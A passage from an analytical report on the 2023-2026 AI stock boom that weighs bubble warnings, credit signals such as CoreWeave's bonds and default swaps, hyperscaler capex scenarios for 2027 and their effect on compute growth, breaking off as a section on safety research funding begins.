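Their main evidence is a backtest, a simulation of how a trading strategy would have performed in the past. Buying and selling US shares according to the Bubble Score would have earned an average of 34.13% a year between 2018 and 2024. They say this beat holding the shares, and that the model keeps false alarms low by being cautious about declaring a bubble. But a cautious model also tends to miss more bubbles, and a trading return doesn't measure its hit rate or its false alarm rate.

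The strategy could have made much of its money without the press data. It treats a price below the fitted curve as a possible chance to buy, and buying after a dip worked well in a period when US shares mostly rose. US shares fell sharply in 2020 and 2022, but both falls were over within about a year. The backtest included no bust like that of 2000 to 2002, when an investor who bought each dip would have kept losing money. The return also depends on whether each curve used only the prices available on the day of the trade.

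## What the signals say about the AI boom

Grotteria and colleagues' index is one of many warnings about AI. Commentators have predicted a bust since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. So far, these predictions have been poor forecasts of a fall in share prices. The Nasdaq was higher a year after each of the eight warnings from 2023 to 2025 in the table below. However, it fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, and some of those warnings may yet prove right.

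### Warnings since 2023

*How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (Ma, 2026) lists the main alarms about the AI boom. Bears (investors who expect prices to fall) warned of a fall each time Nvidia's market value passed another trillion dollars, from $2 trillion to $5 trillion. Other alarms followed a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that there was an AI bubble, and the war with Iran.

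The table combines some of these alarms with surveys, search data and opinions. The earliest warning is from Michael Hartnett, a Bank of America strategist who called AI a "baby bubble" in May 2023. The last three columns give the percentage change in the Nasdaq from the end of the month in which each warning appeared. Recent month-end levels come from StatMuse, and earlier ones are calculated from monthly returns in Nasdaq (2026) and TickerLeague's *NASDAQ Composite (^IXIC) Historical Monthly & Quarterly Returns*.

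| Warning | Kind of signal | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023: "baby bubble" | Opinion | +9 | +10 | +29 |
| February 2024: Nvidia passes $2 trillion | Market data | +4 | +10 | +17 |
| June 2024: Nvidia passes $3 trillion | Market data | +3 | +9 | +15 |
| January 2025: DeepSeek shock | Market data | −11 | +8 | +20 |
| August 2025: first peak in "AI bubble" searches | Web searches | +9 | +6 | +25* |
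| September 2025: Deutsche Bank doubts that spending can keep accelerating | Opinion | +3 | −5 | +22* |
| November 2025: higher peak in searches and news stories | Media measure | −3 | +15 | +5 |
| December 2025: fund managers' top risk is an AI bubble | Survey | −7 | +13 | +4* |
| February 2026: war with Iran | News event | +19 | +18* | Too early |
| June 2026: most Americans in a poll "very concerned" | Survey | +5* | −8* | Too early |

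An asterisk marks a figure for a nearby date (mid-August, October 6 or December 4, 2026) instead of the month's end. The Nasdaq had its record close on October 6, so the two figures that use that date look better than month-end figures would.

The Nasdaq gained an average of 17% in the year after the first eight warnings, compared with an average of about 24% in the year after each month-end between May 2023 and December 2025. Most of the shortfall comes from the warnings of November and December 2025. These two warnings are effectively one piece of evidence, because the twelve-month periods following them both ended after the same sell-off.

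The three warnings from 2023 and 2024 were false alarms under Greenwood and colleagues' rule, which requires a 40% fall within two years. The other warnings are less than two years old, and the DeepSeek shock will be two years old in January 2027. The list is also biased towards failed warnings, because Ma compiled it eleven days after the record close, when any alarm since 2022 had necessarily been followed by a new high.

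The DeepSeek shock shows how hard it is to judge whether even a famous warning was right. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on January 27, 2025, because DeepSeek's model raised doubts about whether AI needed so many chips. Fears about trade probably contributed more than DeepSeek did to the Nasdaq's 11% fall by the end of April, so the fall is weak evidence that the warning was right. The index's lowest close came on April 8, six days after the US government announced new tariffs, according to figures in Dow Jones Newswires' *NASDAQ Composite Rises 1.04% to 22863.68* (2026). Spending on chips did not fall either, since four of the biggest US technology companies later planned to spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

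The scare of August and September 2025 had more to do with revenue. Kahn (2025), in *Is the AI bubble about to burst?*, describes three pieces of evidence:

- A survey by MIT researchers claimed that 95% of companies' AI pilot projects earned no return. Kahn thought the headline misleading, but investors took it seriously.
- US Census Bureau data showed that the share of large companies using AI had dropped from 13.5% to about 12%.
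- Harrison Kupperman, an investor, calculated that AI companies would need another $40 billion a year in revenue just to cover the depreciation of data centres planned for 2025. He put their current AI revenue at $15 billion to $20 billion.

Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) quoted George Saravelos of Deutsche Bank, who argued that AI could keep adding to US growth only if investment continued to accelerate, which he thought "highly unlikely". Over the next year, investment did accelerate, and revenue grew too. By November 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue alone was about $50 billion, more than Kupperman's $40 billion. Kupperman's calculation was a fair test of the data centres planned in 2025, but companies have since committed far more money, so it needs to be redone with the larger figures for both revenue and spending.

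### Search peaks and the news count

US searches for "AI bubble" peaked on August 20, 2025, and worldwide searches peaked a day later, according to AllMind AI. By early October, when American Daily published *Search Interest in "AI Bubble" Collapses* (2025), searches had fallen to 15% of the peak. AllMind AI's *Here's one clear sign investors aren't worrying about an AI bubble* reports that Deutsche Bank's measure of news sentiment also showed less worry.

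Some commentators took the calm as a sign that AI shares could rise further before they peaked, but Deutsche Bank warned that bubbles tend to inflate in waves, so talk of a bubble was likely to return. It returned within weeks, as US searches reached a new high in early November and were still at 84% of that level in mid-month, according to RobotDyn's *AI Interest Soars Amidst Bubble Fears*.

News stories followed the same pattern. *Is the AI boom a bubble waiting to pop?* (Ren and Reinicke, 2026) reports that Bloomberg counted more than 12,000 stories mentioning an "AI bubble" in November 2025. That is about as many as in the previous ten months combined, or roughly ten times the monthly average for that period. The count doesn't adjust for the total amount of AI coverage, but that can hardly have grown tenfold in a month, so most of the increase must reflect more talk of a bubble.

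The Nasdaq had already set a record on October 29 and fell as much as 9% below it in November. Press warnings therefore peaked just after the fall began, much as the tone of the *Railway Times* followed railway share prices. Ren and Reinicke link the increase to warnings from the investor Michael Burry and the Bank of England, which may have affected both press coverage and share prices.

Both low and high levels of public alarm were misleading guides to the next six months of the market. The Nasdaq lost 5% between the end of September 2025, when few people were searching, and the end of March 2026. It gained 15% in the six months after November, when searches and news stories peaked. Two cases are far too few to justify buying whenever press coverage is alarmed, but they don't support selling then either.

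### The bulls' case and the reply to it

Bulls, who expect prices to keep rising, argue that such frequent warnings deserve little attention. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist whom Ma quotes, complained in October 2026 that investors had treated every new weakness as proof that the boom was ending, but shares had then reached new highs. Company profits had also kept growing. But Greenhaus did not expect that AI companies could raise money indefinitely as interest rates rose.

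Some bulls go further and treat the warnings as reassuring. Venu Krishna of Barclays told Ren and Reinicke that scrutiny would prevent a crash, and contrasted it with the "complete excitement" of the dot-com years. That contrast is mostly wrong. Plenty of warnings were published before both the railway and the dot-com crashes, but they didn't prevent either one.

The record of false alarms is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bubble can easily last three years. A bubble with a one-in-ten chance of collapsing each year, as in the earlier example, has a 73% chance of lasting that long. Someone who put the chance of such a bubble at 50% in 2023 should have lowered that estimate only to about 42% after three years without a collapse.

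A warning can also be early and still be right. On November 20, 2026 the Nasdaq closed at about 22,620, slightly below its level at the end of both September and November 2025, so investors who had sold on either date could have bought back at a slightly lower price. If the index fell 40% from its October record, it would stand at about 16,550, below its level after every warning in the table from June 2024 onwards. Investors who sold in May 2023, when the index was near 12,900, could buy back for less only if it fell by more than half from the record. It has fallen that far before, losing 78% in the dot-com crash.

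Dean Baker, an economist who has long called AI a bubble, welcomed the sell-off. In *The AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) argued that an earlier collapse would have been better because the damage grows with the bubble. He also thought shares might partly recover. Someone trying to limit the harm of a bust can reasonably want warnings years in advance, even if a fund manager can't wait that long.

Hartnett studied ten share price bubbles since 1900 and found that, on average, they lasted just over two and a half years and prices rose 244% from trough to peak. The Nasdaq rose about 160% between the end of 2022 and October 6, 2026, a smaller gain over a longer period. Hartnett advised investors not to sell everything even if they believed there was a bubble, since prices usually rise fastest near the end. The advice makes sense for investors who can sell in time, but the same pattern means that late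 buyers risk the largest losses.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

In mid-September 2026, CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* reported that some Wall Street analysts thought the boom was ending. Three weeks later, the Nasdaq reached its record high. The next day, *Investors warn of AI bubble as tech stocks reach record highs* (Rao, 2026) described new warnings, and this time prices fell. The timing is less impressive than it looks because warnings had become so common that one was almost bound to appear within days of any peak.

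Chinese shares had started falling earlier. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that the STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell about 40% between its midyear peak and late October, a loss of roughly $480 billion. The broader CSI 300 lost 8.5% in October alone, its worst month in more than a decade. The STAR 50's fall was about as large as Greenwood and colleagues require for a crash. It was a warning of sorts for US investors, though it came from share prices rather than news coverage.

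In the United States, trouble began at the edge of the industry in early October, when several data centre companies postponed or cancelled share listings, according to Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania*. Investors moved first to chipmakers and then to Amazon and Alphabet, which looked safer, before selling those as well. On November 5 the Nasdaq closed down 5.5%.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed two weeks later in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 17% on November 19, their first day, while the Nasdaq fell 2.25%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026). On November 20 Anthropic's shares dropped 9%, to just above the offer price. The Nasdaq lost 5.28% that day, erasing its gains for 2026 and leaving it 18% below the October record, according to KSL's *Nasdaq wipes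 out gains for the year as Anthropic IPO fails*. Nvidia's shares fell 22.7% over the week. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that week but later returned. The VIX roughly doubled in a week, to 38.5.

David Kelly of JPMorgan Asset Management compared the fall to "a mild cold" that should pass in a week or two. He was partly right, since shares recovered the following week, but the Nasdaq was still on course for its worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reports that the index reached 24,800 on December 1.

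The selling then resumed. On December 4 the Nasdaq fell 2.4%, to 24,187, after reports that OpenAI's revenue had hardly grown in two months and was nearly 20% below its internal target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). That left the index 12% below its record but 4% higher than at the start of the year. It had lost all of the year's gains on November 20 but soon regained some of them. The Nasdaq would have to fall another 32% to complete a 40% crash from its record.

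Part of the decline had causes other than doubts about AI. Investors also expected higher interest rates, and senators were questioning Huang about Nvidia chips that had ended up in China. The report on OpenAI's revenue is more worrying because it concerns whether customers will pay for the data centres.

### Surveys, share sales and Lamont's estimate

The table groups the main readings by what they measure. The news count and the search figures are a year old, so among the media measures only the *Economist* index covers the autumn of 2026.

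| Signal | Kind | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Economist* index, September 2026 | Media measure | 97%, or about 40% in two other models |
| Stories that mention an "AI bubble", November 2025 | Media measure | Over 12,000 |
| US searches for "AI bubble", November 2025 | Web searches | Higher than in August 2025 |
| Bank of America's fund managers, November 2026 | Survey | 34% name an AI bubble as the top tail risk |
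| University of Michigan's consumers, November 2026 | Survey | "Growing anxiety", with no percentage |
| Owen Lamont, November 2026 | Expert estimate | 70% chance of a bubble |
| Net share sales by US companies, year to November 12, 2026 | Market data | $2.4 trillion |
| Nasdaq, December 4, 2026 | Market data | 12% below its record |

*Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 34% of fund managers in Bank of America's poll named an AI bubble as the top tail risk. Because a tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great harm, choosing that answer doesn't mean a manager expects AI shares to crash, or even thinks there is a bubble. An AI bubble was also the top answer in December 2025, and six months later the Nasdaq was 13% higher.

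Two other answers in the November poll are more useful. Fund managers cut their net overweight in technology from 37% to 12%, the largest one-month drop since June 2006. This figure is the share of managers who hold more technology than their benchmark minus the share who hold less, so it reflects what they have done with their money. But the drop came after prices had fallen, and the Nasdaq rose in the year after the 2006 drop. The poll also found that 52% of managers expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Anyone can check that forecast by May 2027 because it has a clear event and a deadline.

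Ordinary Americans are worried too. *Americans Increasingly Alarmed About Tech Industry's Looming AI Bubble* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that nearly 55% of respondents to a June 2026 poll were "very concerned" about the financial threat of an AI bubble. *Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says* (Ehsan, 2026) explains that the University of Michigan's survey found the "growing anxiety" in consumers' own comments but didn't measure how many people shared it. Interviews for the preliminary November results ended on November 2, before the worst of the sell-off.

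The Michigan survey's overall index of consumer sentiment moved in the opposite direction, rising from 48 in October to 51 in November, although sentiment among the people with the most money in shares fell 5%. Preliminary results for December suggested a further improvement, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Most households care more about prices and wages than about Nvidia. A general sentiment index can therefore rise during an AI sell-off, so it would be a poor guide to an AI reversal even if it predicted recessions well.

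Lamont, a fund manager and former finance professor, bases his estimate of the chance of an AI bubble partly on what companies do. He looks for four signs: overvaluation, a widespread belief that prices will keep rising even though they are too high, sales of new shares, and an inflow of new investors. In January 2026 he saw every sign except share sales, and said there was no AI bubble. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble* that by November Lamont put the chance of one at 70%.

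The change came from share sales. Lamont assumes that executives know better than outsiders whether their company's shares are too expensive, so he takes it as a bad sign when companies sell shares. In the year to November 2025, US companies bought back $69 billion more of their own shares than they sold. Over the following year, they sold $2.4 trillion more than they bought back.

However, $2.2 trillion of that comes from the listing of one company, SpaceX, which Lamont counts at its full market value. Without SpaceX, net sales were $192 billion. The seven largest technology companies sold a net $276 billion, so the rest of the market must have bought back about $84 billion more than it sold. Lamont's total is 3.1% of the value of the US market, below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. Without SpaceX, it would be about 0.25%.

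Large technology companies may also be selling shares to pay for data centres, rather than because their share prices are high. Lamont thinks both could be true. His measure still has better historical support than a count of articles expressing worry, since Greenwood and colleagues found that run-ups were more likely to end in a crash when many companies were issuing shares. However, the selling in 2026 is concentrated in a few very large companies.

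Lamont told *Fortune* that a successful Anthropic listing and a wave of smaller ones, perhaps five a week, would help make him certain that AI is a bubble. Anthropic raised its money, but its shares lost most of their early gain within two days, and investors have largely stopped buying new listings by companies that rent out AI chips. Lamont's test could therefore show less evidence of a bubble just when one is ending, because companies can't sell new shares when investors won't buy them.

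Lamont's 70% is also an estimate that a bubble exists, not that it will burst soon. If each half-year has a one-in-six chance of being a bubble's last, as assumed earlier, his estimate implies about a 12% chance of a crash within six months. Some experts are more confident than Lamont that there is a bubble, and others are less confident. Gary Gensler, a former head of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, said in November that AI was "already a bubble" (Landymore, 2026, *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*). Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's public pension fund, told Institutional Investor that there was no bubble yet, because the cost of renting even old AI chips was rising.

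### From the warnings to a yearly risk

Suppose that the event is a crash of at least 40% in AI shares that begins within the next year. For a plausible range of starting chances and likelihood ratios, Bayes' rule gives these results:

| Chance before the warning | Likelihood ratio 1.5 | Likelihood ratio 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 25% |
| 25% | 33% | 50% |

The starting figure of 10% suits the Nasdaq as a whole, which rose about 52% in the two years to its October record. In Greenwood and colleagues' data, an industry's chance of a crash is about 11% a year after a 50% rise and about 31% a year after a doubling, so a starting figure of 25% is reasonable for the parts of the AI industry that rose fastest. Both comparisons are rough, because the Nasdaq is not a single industry and prices have already fallen since October. A full reversal of the boom is much less likely, with a chance of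 about 3% a year based on Goetzmann and colleagues' figures for the whole US market.

A likelihood ratio of 3 is harder to defend for media measures. The *Economist* index may reach it, but only for recognising that a bubble exists. In the San Francisco study, surveys and news text together had a ratio of 2.3 for recessions, and the surveys provided much of the benefit in the six-month forecasts. In the railway and dot-com booms, the tone of the press turned at the same time as share prices or later. A ratio of 1.5 is probably generous for someone who has already used the rise in prices to choose the starting figure, since that rise is also one of the reasons journalists write about bubbles.

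The historical record therefore best supports the figures in the left-hand column, which are about 14% for the Nasdaq and 33% for the AI industries that rose fastest. Press coverage does not justify the 50% in the bottom right corner, although evidence of share sales or falling revenue might.

Applying the rule once for each signal would also be a mistake, because the signals were not independent. Journalists, fund managers, consumers and economists were all watching the same share prices in November 2026, and many of them were reading the same articles. Someone who started at 10% and treated four warnings as independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, would overestimate the probability at 36%.

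## How a market fall would reach AI funding and construction

A fall in share prices slows data centre construction only if it makes funders less willing or less able to keep paying, because it does not directly reduce the cash they have set aside. Some funders can stop within days, while others have signed contracts that run for years.

### Six sources of money

| Source | How a fall in share prices would affect it | Likely delay |
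|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash flow | Indirectly, through worried shareholders and customers who buy less | Several quarters |
| Corporate bonds | Lenders demand more interest, first from weak borrowers | Days to weeks |
| Loans secured on chips and customer contracts | New loans get harder to arrange, but existing ones continue | Months |
| Venture capital | Investors postpone new rounds when they can't expect to sell their shares | One or two quarters |
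| Public listings | Companies postpone or cancel them | Days to weeks |
| Suppliers that fund their customers | The supplier has less cash and less valuable shares to invest | Months |

These delays are rough estimates, guided partly by the dot-com and telecom busts.

The hyperscalers pay the most, and until recently they needed little outside money, but that has changed quickly. By Fitzgerald's count, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together had $62 billion of free cash flow (cash from operations minus capex) in the 12 months to September 2026, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Amazon's free cash flow for the 12 months was −$42.4 billion (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*), yet the company kept its plan to spend $220 billion in 2026.

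Alphabet has turned to investors to help fund capex that exceeds its operating cash flow. In the third quarter, its operations brought in $42.3 billion and it spent $51.4 billion on capex, which had taken only half of its operating cash a year earlier. It borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes, sold $12.4 billion of new shares and bought none back, according to Rijo (2026) in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*.

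Alphabet depends less on investors than Level 3 did in 2000. Over the first nine months of 2026, cash from its operations covered 96% of its capex. Without new money from investors, it could keep building at close to its average pace for 2026, but it could not easily speed up as it plans to. A closed bond market would therefore slow the hyperscalers down, but they would probably not cut spending deeply unless their revenue fell or their managers changed their minds.

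Cloud revenue was growing fast in the autumn of 2026. Amazon's cloud sales rose 39.3% in a year, and Google's doubled to $31 billion (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). But some of the customers are AI developers and startups that pay partly with investors' money. If they can't raise more, they will rent fewer chips, and the hyperscalers' cash flow will weaken some quarters later. This slow route is probably the main way a fall in share prices could reduce capex.

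Deals in which suppliers fund their own customers would make the fall steeper. *Investors Are Getting Palpably Nervous About the AI Industry's Financial Situation* (Tangermann, 2026) describes large companies investing in startups that use the money to buy the same companies' services. If a chipmaker puts $10 billion into a cloud company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. Such deals are easy to arrange while the supplier's share price is high. When the price falls, the supplier stops investing in its customers and loses the sales that its investment funded.

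### What companies have already promised to buy

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments for items such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights. It had also signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that had not yet started. In *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, Rijo (2026) reports these figures from the company's quarterly filing.

Most of this money isn't due soon. Of the $811 billion that Alphabet had committed by the end of June, about $200.7 billion was short-term, according to Shopifreaks' *Alphabet's contracted future spending commitments reach $811B at the end of June* (2026). That is about as much as Alphabet's planned capex for the whole of 2026. Some of the short-term commitments are for electricity and content, which don't count as capex, but their size still suggests that Alphabet would find it hard to halve its spending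 within a year. Alphabet's total commitments had risen by almost $500 billion in three months, so a company can quickly lose room to cut spending.

Alphabet has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' costs for data centres and power equipment. If the tenants of those data centres fail to pay, Alphabet has to cover the payments. A bust could therefore raise its costs just as its revenue weakened.

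Meta has postponed part of its costs. It owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion in total, and Fitzgerald reports that Meta will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. This may make Meta's capex look smaller, but the company will still owe the rent if the boom ends before the payments begin.

Within a quarter, a hyperscaler can stop ordering more chips, signing leases, starting buildings and buying back shares, though Alphabet has already stopped its buybacks. Abandoning a half-finished building or refusing a delivery would be expensive. The company may be able to renegotiate, since a supplier would often rather deliver late than lose a large customer. Commitments can therefore slow spending cuts, but they don't guarantee spending.

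### CoreWeave and the price of credit

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, is much more exposed. Its third-quarter revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), but it has more than $51 billion of debt and other obligations. In early November its bonds due in 2032, which pay 9.625% a year on their face value, yielded more than 16% (Owen, 2026, *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt*). That yield implies a price of about 77 cents per dollar of face value.

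Investors can insure against default with a credit default swap, priced as a yearly percentage of the debt insured. *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt* (Owen, 2026) cites an S&P analyst who says a price of 1,000 basis points, or 10%, is generally a sign of distress. CoreWeave's swaps passed that level in mid-October and reached a record 1,314 basis points on November 25, when insuring $10 million of its debt cost $1.314 million a year.

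Traders usually assume that lenders would recover about 40% of their money after a default, which means that each default costs the insurer 60% of the insured sum. The implied chance of default is then

13.14% / 0.60 ≈ 22% a year

or about two in three over five years. This is close to the figure in the headline of Prior (2026), *CoreWeave (NASDAQ: CRWV) Credit Default Swaps Signal 68% Default Risk*. The true probability is probably lower, because sellers of insurance want to be paid for taking the risk as well as for the losses they expect.

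CoreWeave's managers responded in November by saying that they did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at those yields. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes them as expecting $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from customers within three months. They also planned more loans secured on particular chips and contracts. One such loan, backed by a contract with Meta, was to cost 7% to 7.5% a year, according to *CoreWeave: Meta's Name on the Loan* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Lenders were willing to accept less than half the interest they wanted on CoreWeave's unsecured debt because Meta had promised to pay for the computing. But Meta has to pay only if CoreWeave delivers, so the loan isn't as safe as lending to Meta.

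The plan worked, at least at first. On December 7, CoreWeave announced more than $9.5 billion of new money, which Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, breaks down as follows:

- a loan of up to $4.35 billion to a subsidiary, which Meta's payments will service first
- $3 billion from Jane Street, a trading firm that is also a $6 billion customer, in return for securities that include a right to buy shares at $95
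- more than $1.5 billion paid in advance by a new customer
- about $650 million from shares sold on the market.

The swaps had signalled that borrowing would be expensive, but credit was still available 12 days after the record reading. If the event being forecast is a funding contraction at CoreWeave, the October warning counts as a false alarm so far. CoreWeave is still at risk, because Cape Fear Advisors estimates that 43% to 62% of the principal due in 2027 lies outside the secured deals. The parent company must repay that share, and it no longer wants to borrow at market rates.

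A default would not necessarily shut down many chips. The lenders would have good reason to keep the data centre running under a new owner so that Meta's payments continued, much as other companies took over the telecom networks. New construction would be affected more, because smaller companies without a customer like Meta could not borrow on these terms.

### Three cases for 2027

The four hyperscalers spent more than $515 billion on capex in the first nine months of 2026, including $210 billion in the third quarter. Their full-year guidance totals $720 billion to $740 billion. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 total $1.04 trillion, according to the investment bank Jefferies (金融界, *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元*, 2026). The research firm TrendForce, which counts five more companies, including Oracle and ByteDance, expects $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according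 to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

The table shows what would happen if the four companies met the $1.04 trillion forecast or fell 25% or 50% short of it. It uses $730 billion for 2026, which leaves about $215 billion for the fourth quarter.

| | No cut | 25% cut | 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex in 2027 | $1,040 billion | $780 billion | $520 billion |
| Change from 2026 | +42% | +7% | −29% |
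| Average per quarter | $260 billion | $195 billion | $130 billion |
| Change from the fourth quarter of 2026 | +21% | −9% | −40% |

If companies cut their planned capex by 25%, the annual total would still be a record, about 7% above 2026. Newspapers would report that Big Tech had cut its plans by a quarter of a trillion dollars, and chipmakers' shares might well crash, because investors have priced in growth of 42%. Companies would also have to spend less per quarter than at the end of 2026, so people who order chips or hire builders would notice a decline that doesn't show up in the annual total.

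Only the 50% cut counts as a contraction under the test suggested earlier, a fall of at least 20% in annual spending. To meet it, the four companies would have to spend less than $584 billion in 2027, 44% below the forecast. They could therefore spend far less than Wall Street expects without reducing construction.

A cut of 50% in 2027 looks unlikely. In the telecom and railway busts, spending fell sharply only about two years or more after share prices peaked. AI companies have large commitments too, and in October 2026 managers were describing their 2027 plans with phrases such as "increase significantly". If share prices peaked in October 2026, a contraction would be more likely in 2028. It could come sooner because companies can order servers and networking equipment in smaller batches than a railway line or a fibre network. Alphabet said that this equipment accounted for about 65% of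 its spending on technical infrastructure.

Christopher Wood of Jefferies, by contrast, thinks the capex race may peak in 2026, or at least pause. The research firm Gartner, cited by Ma, calculates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their capex and financing costs and earn a 12% return. If that revenue doesn't come, the companies will eventually have to cut spending, but the calculation gives little indication of which year.

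### From spending to training compute

Spending pays for new chips, which add to the ones AI developers already use. A cut in spending therefore slows the growth of computing power but rarely reverses it.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Assume that chips take a constant share of capex and that a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, which is about the rate the research group Epoch AI has found. The four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, judging by Fitzgerald's figures, and a steady path from there to 2026 gives about $420 billion for 2025. Measured in what a dollar bought in 2026, the stock at the end of 2026 is

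250/1.3² + 420/1.3 + 730 ≈ 1,200

if one ignores chips bought before 2024. Each dollar spent in 2027 then adds 1.3 to the stock.

| | No cut | 25% cut | 50% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the stock during 2027 | 2.1-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Stock at the end of 2027, compared with no cut | – | −13% | −26% |
| Delay by the end of 2027 | – | About 2 months | About 5 months |

Even if the companies spent half of what analysts expect, their computing power would still grow by over 50% in 2027. If spending stayed at $520 billion in 2028, instead of $1.04 trillion, the delay in adding computing power would grow to about ten months by the end of that year.

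The assumption that chips take a constant share of capex matters a lot. If companies finished every planned building and took the whole 50% cut out of chips, spending on chips and networks would fall by 77%, based on Alphabet's proportions, and the stock of chips would grow by only about a quarter. This is close to a worst case, since nobody wants to complete buildings and leave them empty. Companies might equally postpone new sites and fill the ones they have, and the supply of chips would then hold up better than capex.

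Developers use the chips for more than training and can change the share that training gets. Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. Even without a cut, the hyperscalers' stock of chips would only double in 2027, so training could keep up that pace only by taking a larger share of the chips or using them for longer. In a funding contraction, that share could rise or fall. If investors stopped funding developers while customers kept buying, developers would need their chips to serve those customers, and training would shrink by more than the table implies. If customers left, chips would be idle and cheap to rent, and a developer with cash could train more than it had planned.

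Slower growth in compute may also slow the discovery of better methods, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model this effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, defined as the time the tasks take people. They conclude that this length grows at a rate proportional to the growth of compute. Applied to the table, this means that progress in 2027 would be about 80% as fast with a 25% cut as with no cut, and 60% as fast with a 50% cut. The model assumes that AI does not improve its own software quickly enough to make up for missing chips. If it does, a fall in capex would matter less.

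### Which signal would move first

Credit prices for the weakest borrowers would probably move first. Lenders get back at most their principal and interest, so they have more reason to sell at the first sign of trouble than a CoreWeave shareholder, who might accept a high risk of bankruptcy for a chance to multiply the investment. Bonds and credit default swaps also have daily prices, while companies publish their plans once a quarter.

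The autumn of 2026 partly fits this order. CoreWeave's bonds had fallen steeply since April, and the price of credit default swaps insuring its debt was rising in October, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The swap price passed 1,000 basis points about three weeks before the Nasdaq's worst day, but a week after its record close. Press coverage came later still, with MarketWatch reporting the rout on October 14 and Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, on October 15. A count of articles about nervous AI lenders would have jumped that week because journalists were writing about bond prices that were already public.

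Credit prices are also an imperfect signal, because they rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In 2026 the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates while the war with Iran and high oil prices pushed up bond yields. Comparing a company with other risky borrowers helps separate out these effects. In mid-October one CoreWeave bond yielded 15%, while the average for risky companies was 8.41%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave's High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Most of the difference must reflect worries about CoreWeave or its industry. Dan Greenhaus, the strategist who complained about false alarms, pointed out that this was among the riskiest debt in the boom. The price of insuring Alphabet's or Amazon's debt would be more relevant to hyperscalers' capex. Insurance on the strongest technology companies' debt had also become more expensive by November, but from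 a low level.

Share issuance is harder to interpret. As with Lamont's measure, heavy issuance may mean that shares are overpriced or only that companies need cash. A sudden stop in issuance is a better sign of a funding contraction, and it should come within weeks of a fall in share prices.

Order backlogs would probably move last. Amazon's cloud business had $578 billion of unfilled orders (鲍, 2026, *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会*), and Alphabet had $567.7 billion. These totals count contracts already signed, and orders from a customer that is about to run out of money stay in the backlog until it cancels or defaults. A growing backlog is therefore evidence of past demand, but weak evidence that customers will be able to pay. Alphabet's total includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture that it partly owns. CoreWeave's $104 billion backlog also depends in part on its ability to deliver (EconoTimes,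 2026, *CoreWeave Shares Fall 25% While Credit Swaps Top 1,000 Basis Points*).

Spending guidance responds more slowly than credit, but it is much more closely tied to construction because the people who give it also approve the orders. The reason for a change matters as much as the amount. In October Microsoft cut its expected spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, which a news count might record as a retreat from AI. Microsoft attributed the cut to a supply shortage, because outside companies were late in delivering data centre capacity. The hyperscalers gave their first figures for 2026 in January and February of that year. If they follow the same schedule, their first figures for 2027 should come early that year and provide the first direct evidence of whether the autumn's fall in share prices has changed what they intend to build.

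## What a contraction would do to safety research budgets

AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, gets far less money than data centres. Philanthropists expected to give it roughly $1.8 billion in 2026, when the four largest hyperscalers planned about $730 billion of capital expenditure. Many of these donors made their fortunes in technology, so a fall in AI share prices would reduce their wealth. How soon researchers felt the loss would depend on who funds them and how that funder sets its budget.

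### Who pays for the research

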